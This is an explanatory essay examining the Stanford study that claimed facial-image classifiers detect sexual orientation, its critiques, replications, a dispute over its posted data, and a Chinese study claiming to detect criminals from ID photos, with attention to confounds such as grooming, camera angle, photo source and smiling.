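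Gelman and colleagues see nothing wrong with training a classifier on equal numbers of photographs of gay and straight people, because researchers can adjust for the real base rate afterwards. The even split also doesn't affect the AUC. Gelman and colleagues suggest repeating an earlier experiment in which students judged 400 faces, this time with gay people in only 4% of the photographs. That would be informative about human judges, who may guess differently when they expect few gay faces. For a classifier with fixed scores, the formula above already gives the effect of the lower base rate.

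Gelman and colleagues also object that the photographs came from a dating site, where the gay users wanted others to know that they were gay. They suspect that many, if not most, of the distinctive features in such pictures come from deliberate choices. They did not test this, and Gelman later acknowledged in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* that they had not looked into the underlying data. But they proposed training the same kind of classifier to distinguish other pairs of groups, such as the users of two straight dating sites, or people in driver's license photographs from two states. If it could tell the users of two straight sites apart with an AUC of about .81, the same figure for gay and straight men would be much weaker evidence of anything particular to sexual orientation.

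## Did the classifier read face shape or the way people present themselves?

Dating-site photographs are poorly suited to studying face shape. StatsChat (2017), a New Zealand statistics blog, said within days of the first press reports that such pictures should give more hints about orientation than passport photographs do, because "that's what they're for". Gelman and colleagues suspected the same but did not test it. Psychologists had already argued over a similar question about human judges, and part of that argument also applies to software.

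### The earlier dispute over human "gaydar"

In many laboratory studies, people who see equal numbers of gay and straight faces guess orientation correctly about 60% of the time. In *Inferences About Sexual Orientation* (2016), Cox, Devine and colleagues asked whether people base these guesses on the structure of the face or on something else. In five experiments, they paired photographs of gay and straight people with invented statements about interests or careers. Some statements fitted a gay stereotype, some a straight one, and some were neutral. Because the researchers chose the pairings, they could separate the effect of the face from that of the stereotype.

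The stereotypes strongly affected the judgments, and at first the faces seemed to as well. But the photographs came from online personal advertisements, and raters judged the gay men's and lesbians' photographs to be of higher quality. When the researchers used sets of equal quality, the judges no longer told gay from straight people significantly better than chance. Cox and colleagues concluded that orientation "is not visible from the face".

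They also tested the older idea that gay men have more feminine faces. Twenty students rated the men's pictures for femininity, and the researchers used those ratings and photo quality together to predict orientation. Quality was a clear predictor (a standardised weight of 0.50), but femininity was not (0.11, p = 0.44). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reported statistics imply only about 42 photographs. The 95% interval for the femininity weight therefore runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.40, so a moderate effect would fit the data as well as no effect. Raters may also give higher quality scores to faces they find attractive. If so, matching the pictures on quality would also remove some of the difference between the faces.

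Rule, Johnson and Freeman (2016), in *Evidence for the Absence of Stimulus Quality Differences*, objected that Cox and colleagues had found a flaw in their own photographs and assumed everyone else's had it too. Rule's group had published 61 studies of such judgments since 2007, so they checked the pictures in two ways.

First, they had online workers rate the quality of 13 photo sets, 12 from dating sites and one from Facebook, on a seven-point scale, with about 30 workers per set. Gay people had the better photographs in only one set, as Cox and colleagues had found, and straight people had the better ones in four. The other eight sets showed no significant difference. They then used an image-quality program to score the exact pictures in each of the 61 studies and reported no difference in 57.

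The figure of 57 depends on a very strict threshold, which Rule's group set because they were running so many tests. At the usual threshold, nine studies showed a difference, compared with about three expected by chance. The four reversed sets, in which the straight people had the better photographs, are better evidence for the group's position. If judges take a good photograph as a sign that someone is gay, they should do worse than chance on these sets. Rule's group had published above-chance results with pictures from such sets, so photo quality can't be the general explanation Cox and colleagues thought it was.

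Two photographs of equal quality can still differ in grooming, expression, angle and the reason someone chose them, so face shape isn't necessarily the explanation. Rule and colleagues cite evidence that judges use subtle differences in emotional expression, and they accept that people on dating sites may have particular motives for the pictures they post. They also cite studies in which people judged orientation from a voice or from the way a body moved, often more accurately than from a face. These studies do support gaydar, as Rule and colleagues say, but habit and culture influence a good deal of how people speak and move. Photographs also record some behaviour, as Gelman and colleagues point out about a 2012 experiment by Tabak and Zayas, who excluded pictures with glasses, jewellery or scars but left in smiles and the expression of the eyes.

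Cox, Bischmann and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Debunking the 'gaydar' myth* that if judges are right 60% of the time, most of the people they identify as gay in daily life would be straight, because far more people are straight than gay. This is true but unrelated to which cues the judges use.

### A survey of 8,000 Americans

In January 2018, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell, both then at Google, and the psychologist Alexander Todorov made the fullest attempt to explain the Stanford result by self-presentation. They started with the paper's composite faces. Only the straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, and only the gay man and the lesbian had visible glasses. The straight man had more facial hair and darker skin than the gay man.

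To find out whether these differences existed outside the dating site, they surveyed 8,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk. They asked 77 yes-or-no questions, such as whether people wore eyeshadow or glasses or had a beard, along with questions about gender and orientation. The answers matched the composites. Lesbians used eyeshadow much less than straight women did, gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often, and young straight men were more likely than young gay men to have prominent facial hair. Straight men were also more likely to work outdoors, which is a simpler explanation for their darker skin than testosterone, which Wang and Kosinski had suggested in a footnote.

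Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell then showed how much a few of these answers could do. Take a straight woman and a lesbian at random. If only one of them wears eyeshadow, guess that she is the straight one; otherwise toss a coin. This rule was right 63% of the time. Writing s for the share of straight women who wear eyeshadow and l for the share of lesbians who do, the chance of a correct guess is

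s(1 − l) + ½[sl + (1 − s)(1 − l)] = ½ + (s − l)/2

The first term covers the pairs in which only the straight woman wears eyeshadow, and the second covers the coin tosses. A gap of 26 percentage points in eyeshadow use is therefore enough on its own to produce a result of 63%.

Six more questions, about make-up in general, coloured lipstick, long hair, short hair, outdoor work and whether the woman liked how she looked in glasses, raised the figure to 70%. Because the task is to pick one person from a pair, this figure is directly comparable with an AUC. Wang and Kosinski's classifier had scored .71 for women with one photograph. Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation* summarised the finding as a handful of answers doing almost as well as the software.

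The comparison is fair for women and one photograph, but it shouldn't be extended much beyond that. For men, the classifier scored .81 with one photograph and .91 with five, both well above the seven-question example's score. However, a photograph shows far more about someone's style than seven answers do, so a higher score from photographs would be unsurprising even if the classifier used only style.

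Habits of this kind also tend to go together. In a later book with a larger survey, Agüera y Arcas, in *Who Are We Now?*, combined 37 questions about behaviour and appearance, answered by 9,578 Americans, into the one score that best summarised all the answers. He used principal component analysis, which finds such scores from the correlations between answers, and he did not include the respondents' sex or gender. The score still separated most of the men from most of the women, with some overlap. So people differ along a broad masculine-to-feminine scale that consists largely of hair, clothes, grooming and routine. A classifier could place a photograph on that scale without measuring a single bone. (Some of the 37 questions, including the most informative one, on which bathroom people use, concern things no portrait shows.)

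The survey shows that gay and straight people differ enough in visible habits to support a classifier of roughly this accuracy, but not that the Stanford classifier used those habits. The respondents were not the people in the dating-site photographs, and someone who wears glasses may take them off for a profile picture. Two methods can also reach similar accuracy using different information.

To show that habits account for the result, someone would have to remove or measure them in the photographs and see how far the AUC falls. Later researchers did this by masking and blurring pictures and by testing head pose. Even without such tests, the survey meant that defenders could no longer dismiss style as a vague objection. Anyone who wanted to credit face shape now had to show that some predictive accuracy remained once style was removed.

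### How the camera can change a jaw

Eyeshadow and glasses can't explain why a model given only the positions of facial landmarks scored .85 for men. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed camera height as the explanation. They suggested that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller, and that straight women tend to use a higher angle, which makes the eyes look bigger.

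The geometry is simple. Let y be a point's height on the face and z how far forward it sits, both measured from the bridge of the nose. If the camera is raised by an angle θ and tilted down to face the head, the point's height in the picture, ignoring perspective, is

v = y cos θ − z sin θ

Because of the second term, anything that sticks out, such as the tip of the nose, moves down in the picture when the camera is above the face. When the camera is below, θ is negative and the tip moves up.

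Suppose that the tip of a man's nose is 5 cm below the bridge and 2 cm in front of it, that the chin is 12 cm below the bridge and level with it in depth, and that the hairline is 6 cm above the bridge and 2 cm behind it. These are round numbers for illustration. The same face then gives these measurements, in centimetres:

| Distance in the picture | Camera 10° below | Camera level | Camera 10° above |
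|---|---|---|---|
| Hairline to bridge of nose | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Bridge to tip of nose | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Tip of nose to chin | 7.2 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

Moving the camera from 10° below the face to 10° above it makes the nose look 15% longer, the forehead 12% larger and the lower face 10% smaller. Perspective adds to this when the camera is close. If a phone is 50 cm from the eyes, a jaw 10 cm below them is about 1.7 cm nearer to the camera than the eyes in the low shot, and about 1.7 cm further away in the high one. Relative to the eyes, the jaw looks about 7% wider from below than from above.

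The composite gay man had the same longer nose, larger forehead and smaller jaw, which are also three of the differences that Wang and Kosinski had derived from the prenatal hormone theory. For women, the proposed habit is reversed, and so were the differences between the composites.

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell found some support for the camera-height explanation in the composite faces. Nostrils show more when the camera is low, and they were darker in the composite straight man than in the composite gay man. Among women, they were darker in the lesbian composite. But composites of the highest- and lowest-scoring faces can't show how much camera height mattered across the whole sample, which nobody had yet measured.

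The outline of the face alone gave an AUC of .75 for men with five photographs each. If camera height were the only cue, and followed a bell curve of equal width in both groups, the groups' averages would have to differ by roughly 0.95 standard deviations to produce that score, assuming each man always uses the same angle. If a man's angle varies at random from one picture to the next, averaging five pictures cancels much of the variation, and a difference of about 0.43 would be enough. Either is a sizeable difference in habit, and Wang and Kosinski had also limited the range of angles by discarding faces that were turned well away from the camera. Camera height could produce the right kind of distortion, but it would be surprising if it explained the whole outline result without some contribution from expression, weight, beards or actual differences in shape.

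### What Kosinski and Wang answered

In their Author Note, Kosinski and Wang deny that grooming is the whole explanation. They first argue that VGG-Face, the network they used, was "specifically trained to focus on fixed facial features", which reduced the risk that the classifier would pick up something superficial.

This claim overstates what the training does. Learning to match pictures of the same person discourages the network from relying on things that change from one picture to the next, such as a passing shadow, but the network can still use anything that stays the same for one person and differs between people. Glasses, a beard or a habitual angle all help to identify a man if they appear in most of his photographs.

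Even if training suppresses most of the effect of something like make-up, a few of the network's 4,096 numbers may still shift slightly with it. The logistic regression uses whatever differences in these numbers separate the labelled groups, and with thousands of examples it can pick up a faint trace. Using VGG-Face was a sensible precaution, and probably better than training a new network directly on the dating-site pictures. It made some shortcuts less likely but could not rule out the ones that most worried critics.

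Their second argument, that the facial contour alone was predictive, is stronger, because make-up and lighting can't explain that finding. But pose and expression also change the outline of a face, and a beard may affect where software places the edge of the jaw, so all three remain possible explanations besides fixed face shape.

Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach at the University of Washington, make a similar distinction in Calling Bullshit. They grant that the algorithm "seems to be picking something up" from outlines and noses. But they ask for direct measurements in three dimensions, which biologists would expect in any comparison of body shape within a species, because a flat photograph loses too much information. As a control for the composites, they also propose splitting all the photographs into two random pools, training the classifier to tell the pools apart, and blending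 the faces with the highest classifier scores for each pool. Any set of weights will pick out extreme faces that look different from each other, so this would help show how much of the contrast in the published composites came from choosing extremes. It wouldn't separate shape from style, however, because a random split puts about as many beards and baseball caps in one pool as in the other.

The reply's third argument is that a signal from grooming would threaten privacy just as much. That is a reasonable argument about privacy, but it doesn't rebut the critics, who can accept it in full and still hold that the classifier learned nothing about faces.

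### Does the pattern support the hormone theory?

Kosinski and Wang say that perhaps their most important argument is that the differences the classifier found match the predictions of the prenatal hormone theory.

How much a result supports a theory depends on how much more likely the theory makes it:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the theory is true) / P(result if it is false)

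In an invented example, a study has a 90% chance of finding that gay men's photographs look somewhat feminine if the theory is true, and an 80% chance if it is false, because grooming and camera angle would produce the same pattern. The finding is then 1.125 times as likely if the theory is true, which would raise someone's confidence in the theory from 50% to 53%. This ratio is close to 1 whenever a rival explanation predicts nearly the same thing, and the survey and the camera geometry both suggest that one does.

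Bone structure also can't explain parts of the pattern, such as the differences in baseball caps, eye make-up and necklines. If fashion can make photographs gender-atypical in these ways, a gender-atypical jawline in the same photographs is poor evidence of a separate, skeletal cause.

In a footnote, Kosinski and Wang write that the theory predicts gender-atypical preferences as well as gender-atypical faces, so the caps would fit too. But the argument was supposed to show that the classifier was reading bones, and finding a gender-atypical pattern can't show that if the theory is compatible with a difference in bones, taste, or both.

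Bergstrom and West compare the inference to a hypothetical study in which a network picks out born-again Christians from Facebook photographs, and their faces turn out to be lit differently from other people's. Someone who believed that the Holy Spirit fills believers with light would call the finding consistent with that theory. Everyone else would assume that the two groups choose different photographs. Bergstrom and West object to treating a finding that fits a theory as a test of it. The comparison doesn't count against the hormone theory itself, which they acknowledge is somewhat less outlandish than the one about light.

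Even if face shape really did differ with sexual orientation, that would not show that prenatal hormones were the cause. Bergstrom and West list seven other possible mechanisms, including separate genes for faces and for orientation that people tend to inherit together. Kosinski and Wang themselves write that character can influence appearance and appearance can influence character. Three-dimensional scans could show whether face shapes differ, but not which of these causes explains the difference.

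## Did the result hold up on new photographs and on the original data?

Two researchers have repeated the study with photographs they collected themselves. Leuner did it in the master's thesis he finished at the University of Pretoria in November 2018. The other replication is by Wang (2022), in *Where Do We Come From?*, a doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University. It also came out as an article, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), in the journal that had printed the original. (This is Dawei Wang, not Yilun Wang, Kosinski's co-author.)

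Both studies closely followed the original method, including VGG-Face and the penalised logistic regression, and both classifiers performed better than chance. Each pair of AUCs in the table lists men first, then women.

| | Original (2017) | Thesis (2018) | Dissertation (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 35,326 | 20,910 | 31,762 |
| People | 14,776 | 15,431 | 15,464 |
| Source | One dating site | Three dating sites | One dating site |
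| Groups matched on age | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUC, one photograph | .81 / .71 | .68 / .77 | .64 / .69 |
| AUC, three photographs | .88 / .76 | .78 / .88 | – |
| AUC, five photographs | .91 / .83 | – | .80 / .73 |

Some of these counts correct slips in the originals. Leuner gives the number of people as 10,372, but that is the number of men's photographs, and his table of users adds up to 15,431. The same table seems to swap the totals for men's photographs, since it lists only 4,666 photographs for 4,738 gay men. An earlier table more plausibly lists 5,706 photographs of gay men and 4,666 of straight men. Wang's text mentions 15,286 people, but the table in the dissertation adds up to 15,464.

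Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications. The method does work on new dating-site photographs, but it did not reach the original AUC of .81 for men. Wang's 95% confidence interval for men with one photograph runs from .63 to .66. Averaging the scores from all of a man's pictures raised the AUC only to .66.

Wang suggests that a smaller sample or a different website might explain the lower figures. Sample size can't fully explain them. Wang had fewer men than the original study (5,124 against 7,894) but about 50% more women (10,340 against 6,882), and the AUC for women was still slightly lower. The website is a more likely explanation. If it is the reason, the accuracy depends heavily on which site people use and how they present themselves there.

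### Where the photographs came from

Leuner started with a general dating site, Site A, but it had too few gay users, so he added Site B, for gay men only, and Site C, for gay women only. All the straight users came from Site A. He downloaded 90% of the gay men's photographs from Site B and 93% of the gay women's from Site C. Reviewers then drew pictures at random from each group, so the final dataset probably has similar proportions, though Leuner doesn't report them.

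This is a serious confound because anything that marks a picture as coming from Site B or C also marks the person as gay, even if it has nothing to do with the person. Leuner notes that websites may compress images differently and that a model could easily detect the traces. He describes no control for this, although he had the data for one. Site A supplied 11,030 of the original downloads of gay men and 5,951 of those of gay women. If he had shown that the classifier could separate gay from straight users within Site A, the objection would be much weaker.

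The sites may also have had different kinds of users. The original study covered only white Americans, while Leuner included people from many countries, most of them white or Asian. Leuner doesn't say how race or country was divided between the gay and straight groups. If one site had a larger share of white users, a classifier could score well by sorting people by race. Leuner also didn't match the groups on age, and the median was 26 for straight men and 24 for gay men.

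Leakage may also have affected the results. Leuner split the pictures into 20 parts at random and mentions no step that kept one person's pictures together. The effect on the one-photograph test is probably small, because 79% of the people had only one picture. But only people with at least three pictures qualified for the three-photograph test, so almost every picture tested would have had another picture of the same person in the training data. That makes it hard to trust the increase from .68 to .78 for men and from .77 to .88 for women.

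Leuner's account of his scoring is also ambiguous. He writes that he labelled people gay or straight at a cut-off of 0.5 and calculated the AUC from the resulting error rates. If he did exactly that, he calculated the share of people labelled correctly, averaged across the two groups, which is normally lower than the AUC. A figure of .68 would then correspond to an AUC of about .75. But he also defines the AUC correctly and says that it doesn't depend on the cut-off, so he may have calculated it the usual way and described it loosely.

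Wang avoided most of these problems. Wang collected 412,446 images from 76,181 profiles on a single American dating site. Software picked out white people aged 18 to 40 whose apparent gender matched their profile. Wang checked 400 of the remaining pictures by eye and found two people whose ethnicity the software might have got wrong. An automated process paired every gay person with a straight person of the same age who had the same number of pictures. Most importantly, Wang kept all of each person's pictures in the same part of the data during cross-validation.

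With these precautions, the AUC for one photograph was .644 for men and .687 for women. Averaging over all of each person's pictures raised these to .662 and .702. These are the best available estimates of how well the method works on new dating-site photographs.

### The gap between men and women

In the original study, both the classifier and the human judges identified men's sexual orientation more accurately than women's. A reader might conclude that gay and straight men's faces differ more than lesbian and straight women's faces do.

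Both replications found the opposite with one photograph per person. Leuner thinks this may be because his sample included some straight transgender women, whose faces or style might have made the straight group easier to distinguish, but he doesn't say how many there were. Leakage may also have contributed, since 27% of the women in his sample had more than one picture, compared with 15% of the men. In Wang's study, the classifier for women was trained on twice as many people as the classifier for men.

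The gap between men and women in Wang's five-photograph test could easily be due to chance. The score was higher for men (.797) than for women (.732), but only 202 men had enough photographs, and the confidence intervals overlap (.736 to .858 for men and .691 to .774 for women).

The original gap therefore probably reflects that study's photographs more than a difference between the sexes. Human judges also found the men easier to classify, which fits this explanation because they saw the same pictures. Orientation may still affect men's and women's faces to different degrees, but a gap that reverses on new samples can't support a theory about how.

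### Colour, brightness and background

In one experiment, Leuner shrank each photograph to a grid of 5 by 5 squares, each a single colour, leaving no recognisable face. Every square has a value for red, green and blue, so a picture became 75 numbers. A logistic regression trained on these numbers alone had an AUC of .63 for men and .72 for women. A model given only landmark positions, with no colour information, did about as well, scoring .62 and .72.

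Leuner trained a new classifier on the blurred pictures, so the experiment shows that colour is enough to reach .63 for men, but not that the full classifier relied on it. The landmark model reached almost the same figure without colour. The Register (2019) therefore went too far in taking the result to mean that the networks pick up on superficial signs.

The colours in Leuner's data may also reflect race or the source website, since even a coarse grid records skin tone, hair colour and the shade of the background. Wang used a more uniform sample and blurred the pictures in 29 steps, one of which reduced them to 5 by 5 pixels. At that step, with one photograph per person, the AUC was .564 for men and .565 for women. The methods differed, since Wang enlarged the blurred pictures again and passed them through VGG-Face. But the drop for women, from .72 in Leuner's data to .57 in Wang's, suggests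 that much of Leuner's colour signal came from his mixture of sites and people.

Some signal survived even the most extreme blurring. These are Wang's results when the scores are averaged over each person's pictures:

| What the classifier received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | .662 | .702 |
| Picture blurred to 16 by 16 | .594 | .623 |
| Picture blurred to one pixel | .563 | .529 |
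| Central half of the picture covered | .602 | .620 |
| Central 96.7% covered | .568 | .540 |

A photograph blurred to a single pixel holds only three numbers, its average amounts of red, green and blue. These numbers still predicted sexual orientation to some extent, which is evidence that the result does not come entirely from faces. However, most of the classifier's accuracy depended on detail that blurring removes.

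Wang then tested whether the difference in brightness came from skin, as the testosterone footnote in the original study implied. Wang divided each picture into a face region and a background region of equal area and measured the brightness of both on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Gay men's faces averaged .443 and straight men's .426. The backgrounds of their pictures averaged .415 and .397, almost the same difference. Lesbians' pictures were darker than straight women's in both regions.

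Testosterone cannot explain why the backgrounds of gay men's photographs were also brighter. More likely, the groups took their pictures in different light or used different filters. There may still be a small difference in the faces themselves, because gay men's faces were about 5% brighter in red but only 2.5% brighter in blue, whereas their backgrounds were brighter by nearly the same proportion in every colour. Skin tone or make-up could account for that difference.

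In the masking tests, Wang covered the middle of each picture with a progressively larger rectangle. The AUC was still above chance when only a frame about two pixels wide remained visible around the edge of a 224-pixel-wide picture. Kosinski and Wang say that they removed the background and showed the classifier only the facial area. But Wang placed the faces in the same position within the crop as the original study had, so cropping evidently didn't remove everything outside the face.

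The AUCs of around .6 don't measure the background alone, because when the rectangle covers half the picture, the rest can still include hair, ears and neck. Wang also retrained the classifier on the masked pictures, as Leuner had done with his blurred ones. The results therefore show that the edges contain some usable information, but a classifier with access to the whole face may have had little need for it. The heat maps in the original study suggest that the original classifier used the background very little.

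Wang describes the effects at the halfway stage as "huge", but psychologists would normally call them small to medium. By the bell-curve formula from earlier, AUC = Φ(d/√2), an AUC of .62 corresponds to a difference of 0.43 standard deviations between the groups' average scores.

### Camera angle, smiles, beards and glasses

The camera-height explanation rested on composite faces until Leuner measured the angles. Face++ estimates how far a head is raised or lowered relative to the camera (pitch), tilted towards a shoulder (roll) and turned to one side (yaw), and he calculated the correlation of each with orientation:

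| Angle | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | .03 | .10 |
| Roll | .16 | .05 |
| Yaw | −.01 | .03 |

The same bell-curve formula gives an AUC for each angle. The difference d follows from the correlation r between the angle and membership of one of two equal groups:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For men, the pitch correlation of .03 gives a difference of 0.06 standard deviations and an AUC of .52. The difference would have to be at least 0.43 standard deviations to explain the original result for the outline of men's faces. Leuner excluded pictures with a pitch of more than 10 degrees, which hides some of the variation, but the original study used the same limit. Pitch also doesn't measure how close the camera was. Still, this is good evidence that camera height was not the main reason for the men's result. The explanation fits the women's data better, since the correlation of .10 gives an AUC of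 .56 and straight women favoured the higher angle, as predicted.

Leuner's summary that head pose is "not correlated" with orientation is too strong. Five of the six correlations were statistically significant, and the correlation with roll among men corresponds to an AUC of about .59. Roll can't explain the landmark results, because tilting a picture doesn't change the distance between two points on it. But VGG-Face takes the picture itself as input, so it might respond to the tilt.

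Expression matters a little more. Wang used Face++ to score 12 features in each picture: six facial expressions, three head angles, smiling, whether the eyes were open, and glasses. A classifier given only these features had an AUC of .551 for men and .609 for women, and smiling was the most useful feature. The women's result is only about half as far above chance as the .702 for the whole image, though Wang calls the two almost comparable.

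Which group smiled more is more informative than the AUC. In Wang's sample, straight men smiled more than gay men. In the composite faces that Leuner made from his highest- and lowest-scoring pictures, gay men clearly smiled more. Composites exaggerate differences, so the comparison is rough. But a cue that reverses between samples looks much more like a local habit than a stable sign of orientation.

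Leuner also tested whether facial hair explained the classifier's performance. In his sample, 57% of straight men's pictures and 44% of gay men's showed a beard, moustache or stubble. He selected pictures so that exactly half in each group showed facial hair, then trained the classifier again. The AUC for men fell from .68 to .67, so the presence of facial hair explains very little of the performance. The style of facial hair could still matter, since he counted stubble and a full beard as the same thing.

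His test of glasses gave a similar result, .67, but we learn almost nothing from it. Glasses appeared in about 20% of both gay and straight men's pictures, so balancing them removed no difference. Among women, glasses appeared in 20% of lesbians' pictures and 4% of straight women's. Someone who guessed from glasses alone, and tossed a coin when they didn't help, would be right 58% of the time. Leuner left women out of this test because too few straight women wore glasses.

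Leuner's last test of self-presentation used six portraits from the essay by Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell. Three people had each posed twice, once in a stereotypically straight style and once in a stereotypically gay one, changing their glasses, facial hair or make-up and the camera angle. All three of Leuner's machine-learning models gave both pictures of each person the same label. He puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 512 and concludes that deliberate changes of appearance don't affect the models.

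That calculation treats every label as a coin toss. But VGG-Face is designed to produce similar numbers for two pictures of the same person, so we should expect the labels to match. A score can also change a lot without crossing the cut-off and changing the label. Even the model that received 25 blocks of colour was consistent, and Leuner suggests that this may be because the lighting, background and clothing colours were similar in each pair. Three people are also too few to support a general claim.

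### What is left of the evidence for face shape

Leuner also rebuilt the landmark model, which was the original study's best evidence for face shape (.85 for men and .70 for women with five photographs). He measured the distances between points within each part of the face and divided them by the distance between the eyes to correct for the size of the face in the picture. With three photographs, his model scored .68 for men and .81 for women, though leakage may have inflated the scores, particularly the women's.

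The ranking of facial parts by predictive value also changed. In the original study, the contour was at least as informative as any other part. In Leuner's data, the best predictors were the eyes for women and the eyes and eyebrows for men. The contour was among the least useful parts, and men's noses had no predictive value. If prenatal hormones had consistently affected jaws and noses, one would expect the result to hold up best for those parts.

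But landmarks did predict orientation in the new photographs, and camera height can't explain much of that among men. Expression, body weight, the different websites and real differences in shape are all still possible explanations. Leuner leaves the question open. Wang didn't test landmarks and concludes that dating photographs are unfit for answering questions about morphology.

### The dispute over the original data

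*Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, which Gelman published on his blog on 6 December 2024, relays an analysis that found a problem with the original study's posted data. An anonymous psychologist and a collaborator had studied successive versions of the data and code that Wang and Kosinski put online.

They first checked the step that removed some users at random to balance the groups. If the removal was random, shuffling the list of users and running the step again should sometimes give numbers like those in the paper. In March 2022 they did this five million times. The number of gay men left ranged from 3,994 to 4,110, while the paper reports 3,947. The number of lesbians left ranged from 3,760 to 3,846, while the paper reports 3,441.

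The critics decided that someone must have sorted the data by hand, and called this "the only viable conclusion". Gelman wasn't convinced, saying that there is always something you haven't thought of. He did accept that the authors seemed not to have assembled the dataset quite as they described. He had not looked at the raw data or tried to run the code.

One possible explanation is that the posted data are not the data the authors analysed. According to a note at the top of their code, they removed some variables to protect people's anonymity and added a little random noise to others, including age. The balancing step uses age, so the noise could change which users it removes. Nobody has shown that a little noise could leave over 300 extra lesbians in the sample. The files also changed after publication. With the version online in February 2023, the critics got the same counts after every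 shuffle, but those counts still didn't match the paper's. The post includes no explanation from the authors for the change, and they should give one.

The critics also shuffled the newer data once, applied the balancing step and retrained the classifier. Every AUC was below .57, compared with .81 and .71 in the paper. Gelman thought this looked like a large systematic error, more than a difference in counts. If right, this finding would be far more damaging than the other one.

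Mismatched labels and face vectors could produce such a result. The order of the rows in a dataset should make almost no difference to a classifier, provided that each person's label and face vector move together. If only the labels move, each person is paired with a stranger's face vector, and the signal disappears, however strong it was. According to the note in the code, the authors also "reordered" the face vectors. They may have meant the numbers within each vector, which would be harmless if they used the same new order for everyone. If they meant the vectors themselves, the code has to match vectors to people, and a shuffle could break that match.

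A completely broken match would give an AUC within .01 or .02 of .50 in the one-photograph test, because the sample is large. The post reports only that all the figures were below .57, which is consistent with a broken match but doesn't establish one. It doesn't report the obvious check, which is to run the same code on the data in their posted order. If the AUC were about .81 before shuffling and close to .50 afterwards, the matching would be the first thing to suspect.

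Careful selection of users is a less likely explanation for the collapse, because the excluded users would have had to show little of the pattern found in the included ones, or even the reverse. Wang's replication also makes it hard to believe that the original photographs contained almost no signal, since photographs gathered in much the same way gave .64 for men and .69 for women, though it cannot confirm the original .81.

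Neither the authors nor the journal replies in the post or its four comments, which are mainly about whether such research is worth doing. The anonymous psychologist wrote that someone seemed to have "fudged" the data, but the evidence doesn't establish misconduct. The counts don't match, which the authors should explain, and accuracy collapsed, which someone needs to check while making sure each label stays matched to its vector.

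Wang and Kosinski removed the facial landmark positions from the posted data to protect anonymity, so outsiders can't rerun the most interesting part of the study, the analysis that produced the score of .85 for men.

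## Why do critics reject the studies that claim to recognise criminals?

The two best-known studies of criminality took the criminals' photographs from one kind of source and everyone else's from another, so any difference between the sources could be mistaken for a sign of criminality. The Stanford study at least drew its gay and straight users from the same dating site. Critics also object that an arrest or a conviction is a poor record of who has committed a crime, and some argue that no software could ever identify criminals from photographs.

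### ID photographs from China

*Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) reprints Wu and Zhang's original paper beneath a reply to its critics. They had collected ID photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or visible scars. They found the pictures of the 1,126 non-criminals on the internet. These men included waiters, taxi drivers, lawyers and professors, and about half had university degrees.

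The other 730 men were the criminals. Police had published 330 of their pictures in notices for wanted suspects, and one city's police department supplied the rest under a confidentiality agreement. The paper's counts don't match, since it lists 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders, which makes 771.

Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, removed the colour and evened out the brightness. They then trained four kinds of classifier and tested them by tenfold cross-validation. The best, a neural network, labelled 89.51% of the men correctly and had an AUC of .95. Calling every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time. Logistic regression, the weakest of the four, had an AUC of .87. Wu and Zhang concluded that such classifiers can make "reliable inference on criminality".

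Bergstrom and West reject this conclusion in Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning* without disputing the accuracy figure. They point out that the non-criminals' pictures came from websites where someone had presumably picked them to make a good impression, while the criminals' pictures were ID photographs, which are not chosen to flatter. They suspect that the network learned to distinguish these two kinds of picture, largely by whether the person was smiling.

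Their evidence comes from the three facial measurements that Wu and Zhang singled out as most distinctive. When people smile, the corners of the mouth spread and the upper lip straightens. A smile should therefore widen the angle between two lines drawn from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth, and reduce the curve of the lip. On average, the non-criminals had a wider angle and a less curved lip than the criminals. The averages below are for measurements that Wu and Zhang rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column uses their averages and variances to estimate how well each measurement would separate the groups by itself, assuming it follows a bell curve within each group.

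| Measurement | Criminals | Non-criminals | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle from nose tip to mouth corners | 0.30 | 0.39 | .70 |
| Curvature of the upper lip | 0.58 | 0.49 | .68 |
| Distance between inner corners of the eyes | 0.39 | 0.41 | .55 |

The two measurements that a smile changes are much more useful than the one it barely affects. This supports Bergstrom and West, but not conclusively, because the eye measurement looked more distinctive than its averages suggest when Wu and Zhang compared the full distributions. Also, none of the three measurements comes near the network's AUC of .95, so the network must have used more than any one of them.

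Bergstrom and West also looked at the paper's sample photographs and composite faces, and saw frowns on the criminals and faint smiles on the others. But the sample photographs show only six men. A proper test would score every picture for smiling, match the groups on that score and retrain the network. Outsiders can't do this without the photographs, so the smile explanation is plausible but unproven. The broader objection, that the groups' pictures came from different sources, doesn't depend on it.

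### Did the paper's own checks deal with the problem?

In one test of their result, Wu and Zhang gave the photographs random labels and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as proof that the original result did not come from overfitting, meaning the memorising of chance patterns. Calling Bullshit agrees that overfitting was probably not the problem. But random labels also break the link between a picture's label and its source, so if the network had been detecting website portraits, its accuracy would have fallen in the same way.

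They also added random noise to the pictures to mask any trace of the camera. With the strongest noise, the network's accuracy dropped from 89.5% to 76.9%. The drop is hard to interpret because noise hides fine facial detail as well as camera traces. More usefully, they trained classifiers on only the positions of facial landmarks, and the best was right 83.7% of the time. Camera traces can't directly explain that figure, but expression and camera angle can, as with the landmarks in the Stanford study.

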